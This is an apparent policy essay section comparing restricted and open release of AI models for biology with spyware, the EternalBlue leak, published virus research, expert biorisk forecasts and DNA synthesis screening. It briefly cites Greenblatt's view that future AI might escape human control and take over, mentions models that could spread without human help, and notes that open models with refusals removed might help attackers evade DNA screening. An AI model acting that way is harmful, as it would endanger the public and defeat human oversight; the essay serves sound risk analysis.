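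Courts have rarely punished anyone over spyware. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. Their sentences are suspended while they appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance. In September a US judge dismissed the El Faro journalists' lawsuit because the case did not belong in California.

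Poland has gone further than most countries in investigating its own officials. On 1 December its prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The next day Donald Tusk, the prime minister and himself a target, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO did not respond to requests for comment but has rejected similar claims before. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs part of the delivery system and monitors customers' systems. Amnesty also found evidence that Intellexa could access its customers' systems remotely.

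If Tusk is right, the seller could have noticed the abuse, but it continued anyway, whereas if NSO is right, it sold a powerful tool without being able to see how customers used it. An AI developer faces a similar choice about monitoring when a government wants to run a model on the government's own computers. Monitoring a customer helps only if the developer has both a reason to intervene and the power to do so, and it may have less reason to intervene if the government is its most valuable client.

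The restriction has been more effective, though not perfect, at keeping spyware away from private criminals. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. The sale failed because the intended buyer reported him. In 2024 Google found hackers it linked to Russian intelligence using attack code identical or very similar to code that NSO and Intellexa had used. Google could not tell how the hackers got the code.

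States would probably misuse a biological AI model less often than they misuse spyware. Spying on a critic is cheap, useful to the government and easy to deny, whereas most governments have concluded that biological weapons have little military value. Spyware is a better guide to the small poisonings that security services carry out, since these have similar targets and motives.

### The theft of EternalBlue

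The US National Security Agency discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote a tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017.

Other states soon used EternalBlue in damaging attacks. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread software that locked people's files and demanded payment. Its suspected victims included FedEx and Britain's National Health Service, and five governments blamed North Korea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *WannaCry*. In June, NotPetya used the same tool to hit the shipping company Maersk, the drug company Merck and several hospitals. NetSec.news puts NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. The United States charged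 six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack in 2020, according to Willkie's *DOJ indicts six Russian hackers accused of unleashing NotPetya malware* (2020).

Ordinary criminals used the leak too. One network of hijacked machines used EternalBlue to infect more than 526,000 Windows computers and secretly mine cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News. A third large attack that year, Bad Rabbit, used another leaked NSA tool.

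The leaked tools had been secret for more than five years, but within two weeks of publication they had infected over 200,000 systems, according to *The Shadow Brokers*. WannaCry came four weeks after publication, and NotPetya less than eleven weeks after. Nobody could take the files back, and as late as 2022 there was still no official account of how they had leaked, according to emptywheel's *18 USC 793e in the Time of Shadow Brokers and Donald Trump* (2022).

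Secrecy had also delayed the defence, because the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft, according to Fortune (2017). Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. An earlier warning would have given them years instead of weeks to do so. This is the clearest of the five cases of restriction weakening defenders.

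The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw privately and let people install the fix without ever publishing the tool's working code. An AI developer can do much the same by giving vaccine makers and screening companies access to a new model before anyone else.

### Published research on dangerous viruses

Scientists have also deliberately released sensitive knowledge. In 2005 researchers published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions, and reconstructed the virus in a high-security laboratory. In 2012 two teams published work on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread through the air between mammals. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

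Anyone could read these papers, and no known attack has been traced to them. The 1918 and H5N1 papers had public-health aims, such as understanding severe influenza and recognising dangerous changes in wild viruses. The horsepox team wanted to develop a safer vaccine. Critics said all this work might also help an attacker, and disagreed with the scientists about whether the benefits justified the risk.

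In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that journals leave important details out of the H5N1 papers and that only people who needed the full text should get it. Officials could not find a practical way to run a system for sharing the full text this way across many countries. In March 2012, the advisers reversed their recommendation after seeing revised papers and new information, and both papers appeared in full within a few months.

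The absence of an attack is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low. The three releases have been public for a combined total of about 44 years. The rule used earlier for capable people gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about a 7 per cent chance of an attack per release each year. The true risk may be almost zero, but the record is also consistent with an average of one attack every 15 years per release.

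The most likely explanation is that someone who has read a paper still has to do the hardest steps, which require materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Governments also continued to control samples of the most dangerous viruses after publication. An open model can help more than a paper because it can answer follow-up questions and help when an experiment fails. The Active Site trial suggests that this made at most a modest difference to novices in mid-2025, but the advantage over a paper should grow as models improve.

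### How closely do the cases resemble AI?

The value of each comparison depends on whether it shares a few practical features with an AI model that can help with biology.

| | Is there a scarce material to control? | Is it free to copy? | Can defenders fix the weakness? | Can investigators trace its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Chemical weapons | For some agents | No | Partly | Often, but slowly |
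| Spyware | No | If the code leaks | Yes, until someone finds a new flaw | Often, from infected phones |
| Leaked hacking tools | No | Yes | Yes, within weeks | Sometimes |
| Published virus research | Partly, samples and synthetic DNA | Yes | Slowly, with vaccines | Rarely |
| AI models for biology | Partly, samples and synthetic DNA | Yes, if someone has the weights | Slowly, with vaccines | From the developer's records, if there are any |

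Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case for restriction but the least similar to AI. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since training a leading model takes a great many of them. But running a finished model takes far fewer, and people can rent them by the hour. The comparison fits the later stages of a biological attack better, because an attacker still needs physical materials. But unlike uranium, bacteria can be grown from a small sample, and many dangerous organisms occur in nature.

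The record of chemical weapons may overstate what outsiders could do with biological ones. The Center for New American Security's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) concluded from Aum's history that terrorists would find chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that trained people can follow a chemical recipe without the "hands-on feel" needed to grow bacteria. If AI eventually supplied much of that practical skill, the gap in accessibility would shrink.

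Like model weights, EternalBlue is a file that anyone can copy almost for free. Microsoft had a fix ready before the leak, but the damage was still enormous because people were slow to install it. After a biological attack, defenders would have to wait much longer for a new vaccine than for a software fix.

This difference also affects whether release would take a weapon away from those who already have it. If NSO published everything Pegasus relies on, Apple and Google could fix the flaws it exploits, and NSO's government customers would lose much of their power to spy. Nobody can correct a weakness in the human body with a software update, so publishing a biology model would give it to other attackers without taking it away from a state weapons programme.

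Misuse is harder to trace with AI than with the other technologies. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. Its investigators had the remains of the cylinder, 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, but the finding still took more than nine years. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, which is how researchers outside government have found most of the abuse. A disease might show signs of having been engineered, but it would not normally show which AI model, if any, had helped. Only the developer's records could show that, and the developer would have no records of how someone used a private copy of an open model.

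### Fewer misusers, and the danger of a leak

Restricted technologies usually had fewer misusers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and private criminals have mostly gone without the best spyware. EternalBlue had one known user before it leaked, but within months at least two more states and many criminals were using it. The virus papers are the exception, since their full publication led to no known misuse. This suggests that releasing knowledge adds little danger while some other step needed for misuse remains very difficult.

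Restriction did much less to restrain those who kept access. The United States used atomic bombs while no other country had them, Syria used chemical weapons on its own people after joining the treaty that bans them, and elected governments used spyware against their critics. In the formula for attack frequency, restriction would reduce the contribution from outsiders but leave the contribution from states largely unchanged. None of these cases establishes that exclusive access made states more aggressive than they would have been if everyone had the same technology.

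A restriction can fail more suddenly when what is stolen is ready to use. A. Q. Khan's customers needed years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into enrichment plants, while attackers could use EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA, the day it was leaked. Stolen model weights would spread as quickly as EternalBlue did, but turning a model's advice into a biological weapon would still take time.

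A leak also matters only while the stolen model is ahead of what people can already download. Closed models currently lead open ones by roughly four months. If a restricted model had a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 3.5 per cent over four months and 41 per cent over five years. If every leading developer stopped publishing weights, the lead could grow to years. Restriction would then keep more people from the best models, but a single theft would do much more harm.

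The five cases are also a biased sample, because failures such as WannaCry get more attention than technologies that a few institutions keep safe for decades. The record may therefore make restriction look less reliable than it is. But secrecy can also hide abuse, and the spyware cases became public largely because outside researchers could examine the victims' phones.

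## What do forecasters expect, and how much would other defences change it?

Biological attacks are too rare for the historical record to show how likely the next one is, so researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates under different assumptions about AI and defences.

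### What the experts expected of AI

With no assumption about AI, the median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent, or one epidemic in about 330 years. The institute then described 13 things language models might become able to do. Several of them raised the median to 1.5 per cent, or one epidemic in about 67 years. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists' answers were similar.

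The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median participant did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The forecasts would therefore put the risk at 1.5 per cent a year now, if the experts meant their estimates to depend on the test result alone. But they may have treated the test as a sign of broader practical usefulness, which a model can lack even if it answers the questions well.

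### Closed models plus screening

To measure the value of defences, the institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if both leading models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

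Together, the measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. Each measure's share of that reduction could vary widely. If each independently left a third of the added risk, the two together would leave a ninth, which is close to the experts' estimate. But the total would be the same if screening accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and then it would matter much less whether weights were public.

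Screening is also unusually well suited to this scenario, because an amateur who builds a virus from its genetic sequence needs synthetic DNA or RNA, which gives a supplier a chance to intervene. Screening would do less against attacks that don't depend on ordering synthetic DNA or RNA.

In this scenario, the public can still use closed models, so the forecasts don't directly cover restricting access to elites. With both measures in place, the experts expect AI to add only 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, or one extra epidemic every 1,000 years. If they are right, removing the public's access as well could prevent at most that much, and even a small increase in danger from states could cancel the benefit.

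### After the laboratory trial

In April 2026 the institute published a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. They questioned 30 generalist forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the results of the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage on the main laboratory measure.

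Most participants had expected AI to help much more than it did. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI, but fewer than 7 per cent of either group did. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent. The generalists were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. The earlier panel, by contrast, had expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test. Experts have therefore underestimated how well models answer questions and overestimated how much the answers help a novice in a laboratory.

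Participants also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent before they learned the trial's results, even though models had already passed the virology test. This was a different group answering a slightly broader question, but its median suggests that people don't put the risk at 1.5 per cent just because models have passed the test. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

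Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. These forecasts include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so some of the risk would remain even if nobody misused a model.

Parry and colleagues also asked participants what they would forecast if a trial produced more worrying results. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. Participants expected lower success rates in the near term, predicting that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in 2030. The 2030 figure could easily be too low,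 because the 2025 panel badly misjudged the speed of AI progress.

### From probabilities to deaths

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that about 100,000 more people would die each year, on average, if developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. His baseline was a world in which all such models were closed and had good safeguards, so his estimate also compares open release with closed public access.

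Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or an average death toll of about 100 million per pandemic. Greenblatt considers the figure very uncertain, and rare pandemics much worse than COVID-19 could explain some of the gap.

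The estimate assumes that at least a few people with some competence want to kill on a huge scale. Greenblatt thinks their number could grow if an early attack was widely publicized and inspired imitators, as happens with mass shootings in the United States. He also assumes that closed models' safeguards would prevent most of the harm, and that DNA screening will not improve much.

| | Event | Chance per year without the AI capability | Chance per year with it | Expected deaths added per year |
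|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25–1.5% | Not estimated |
| Parry and colleagues, median participant | Similar, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7%, if AI makes novices five times as successful | Not estimated |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1% | 12,000 |
| Greenblatt | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Not estimated | Adds somewhat more than 0.1 points | 100,000 |

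Greenblatt expects a smaller increase in probability than Righetti, but his total is about eight times Righetti's because he assumes a far deadlier event. Righetti's central estimate for one epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. But Righetti also considered AI that helps people discover new viruses that could cause epidemics, which would raise total expected deaths to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million. Greenblatt's figure is well inside that range.

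The rough agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters could share the same mistakes, particularly about how many people would try to start an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run his survey of reviewers, and specialists in this small field read one another's work.

### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so he puts the damage from open release at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits would be that large, because most people could get the same benefits from a closed model. On those grounds alone, he thinks open release of such models would do more harm than good.

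He still thinks that people who worry mainly about larger dangers from AI should not campaign against it. His main concern is that future AI systems might escape human control and take over, which he considers about 30 per cent likely. Open weights allow researchers outside the big companies to study how models work and make them safer, and they show the public what AI can do. He also thinks that fighting the many supporters of open models would use up political influence that safety advocates need elsewhere.

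This argument depends on the difference between the death tolls expected from AI takeover and from open release. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and related dangers to kill about 20 per cent of humanity on average, or some 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, that would be one 16,000th as many, so on his numbers release would be worthwhile even if it reduced the larger danger only very slightly. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that open models do nothing to prevent it, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of biological risk.

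The benefit of open weights to safety research is also doubtful. One reader objected that researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models, which are cheaper to filter for dangerous biology, and keep the largest closed without hindering much safety research.

Greenblatt does not campaign for open release either. He wants companies that publish open-weight models to test them properly, remove virology from the training data and support better DNA screening. He would probably oppose open release of models that greatly accelerated AI research or could survive and spread without human help. He thinks the case against release would also be stronger for models that helped experts develop new biological weapons.

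### Would a small attack come first?

The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights for a different reason (*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He expects governments to restrict open models after the first small disaster, before anyone can cause a large one.

Alexander argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly, even excessively, once it has done some harm. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. That might mean anthrax letters that kill two people instead of one, and he expects even this to cause enough panic for a ban. He notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody, and that most of the classic agents do not scale up to mass killing.

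He also gives the best counterargument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI goes from helping a little to helping enormously. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attempts both more frequent and deadlier, and that AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments sooner anyway.

The strength of the counterargument depends on how often noticeable attacks occur and how long AI takes to go from slight to enormous help. As an invented example, suppose that this takes two years, and that small attacks investigators could link to AI happen at random, once every five years on average. There would be a 67 per cent chance of no warning attack in those two years. If such attacks happened once a year on average, the chance would fall to 14 per cent. At anything close to the historical rate of attacks, it would be unwise to count on a warning.

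A warning might also have little effect. Investigators might be slow to recognise an attack, as they were in Oregon in 1984, or never learn that AI had helped. An American ban would not stop people from using models they had already downloaded, and it would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

The gradual path from small attacks to large ones that Alexander describes fits anthrax better than a contagious virus. An attacker with anthrax might kill two people, then ten, as their methods improved. An engineered virus that failed to spread might harm almost nobody, while one that spread well could kill millions, so there might be no medium-sized disaster to react to first. The forecasts above mostly concern contagious diseases.

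Later events could show who is right. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, including how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. Distributors, such as the companies that host open models, matter most under open release, while the developer and the government make nearly all the important decisions under restricted access.

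### How screening narrows the gap

Synthesis screening works the same way regardless of who has access to a model. A supplier compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, whether the customer planned the work with an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for screening partly on the grounds that some developers will probably keep publishing models without safeguards.

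The earlier worked example shows how this changes the comparison. Suppose screening stopped 70 per cent of the otherwise successful attacks by outsiders, 30 per cent of those by insiders and none of those by states. As before, k is the factor by which sole access increases attacks by states, and all the figures are invented.

| Successful attacks per year | Restricted access, no screening | Open release, no screening | Restricted access, screening | Open release, screening |
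|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Insiders | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.0105 |
| States | 0.002k | 0.002 | 0.002k | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.02 + 0.002k | 0.047 | 0.01 + 0.002k | 0.0215 |

If states behave the same under both arrangements, screening reduces the number of attacks that restriction prevents from 0.025 a year to 0.0095. Screening also lowers the value of k above which restriction leads to more attacks than open release, from 13.5 to 5.75. At 5.75, there would be one state attack every 87 years instead of every 500. Better defences against private attackers therefore reduce the benefit of restriction, and a smaller increase in state attacks would be enough to make it the worse policy.

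The example assumes that screening works equally well under both arrangements, but it might not. Righetti includes help with avoiding DNA screening and the police among the AI abilities that would increase the risk, and an open model whose refusals have been removed would be more likely to give such help. Specialised AI tools might also design harmful sequences that screening software does not recognise. In either case, screening would do less to reduce the difference in risk between the two arrangements.

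### Where screening rules stand

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaced the US government's 2024 screening framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory) from certified suppliers.

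Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also check orders with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and new benchtop machines must not run jobs that such a system has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

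Its main weakness is that it works through federal grants, which the outsiders in the forecasts do not have. It affects them only if their supplier also screens private customers, which suppliers are not required to do. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Scientists cautiously welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will push suppliers to screen every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, does not cover the many benchtop machines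 already in use, and does not address other ways of making a dangerous pathogen.

Closing the gap for private customers would take a law. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June and signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress. NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is, and hopes it will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so sponsors would have to introduce the combined bill then.

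American rules could still influence suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers. This could spread screening faster than a treaty, but a supplier with no American business would lack this incentive.

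Advocates' targets suggest how much remains to be done. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened, and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of catching it. They also want policies to keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through, since attackers who knew would not choose at random.

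### Whom screening misses

Screening DNA orders affects states least. A government can make DNA in its own laboratories or instruct a national supplier to fill an order, and a military institute may already have the pathogens it wants. An insider with access to a stored pathogen may not need to order DNA either, as in the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters.

None of the best-known biological attacks relied on synthetic DNA, so screening does little to prevent attacks like them. It mainly guards against amateurs building viruses, which AI might make common. Screening therefore reduces the risk that differs most between open release and restricted access, but it barely reduces the risk from states, which would have the best models under either policy.

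### Defences after an attack

Public-health defences begin to work after an attack, so they protect people whoever is responsible. They include monitoring for unusual diseases, hospitals that can cope with an outbreak, and factories that can make vaccines and drugs quickly. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospitals because they also help against natural pandemics. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists project (FAS, 2026) favoured several layers of defence, from model safeguards and DNA screening to preparations that limit the harm when prevention fails.

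Early detection is especially valuable against a contagious disease. If cases doubled every five days (an invented figure), health officials who discovered an outbreak 20 days sooner would face a sixteenth as many cases. Contact tracing and isolation might then be enough to stop the outbreak, whereas a new vaccine would still take months.

If such defences halved deaths from every kind of attack, they would also halve the difference in expected deaths between open release and restricted access, without changing which was worse. In practice, they may work better against some attackers than others. Vaccines and treatments already exist for several known diseases that a private group might use, but a state could develop a new disease and prepare for it in secret. Public-health measures would then reduce deaths from private attackers more than deaths from states, so the comparison would again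 depend more on how states behave.

Preparation could also make states less willing to attack, as *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper combines prevention, detection and response with attribution (identifying who carried out an attack). A government has less reason to spread a disease if it expects the victims to contain the outbreak and trace it to the attacker. Such preparation would help under any access arrangement, but it would matter most if restricting models gave a few states a secret advantage. It would do much less to prevent assassinations with toxins, which do not depend on an outbreak spreading.
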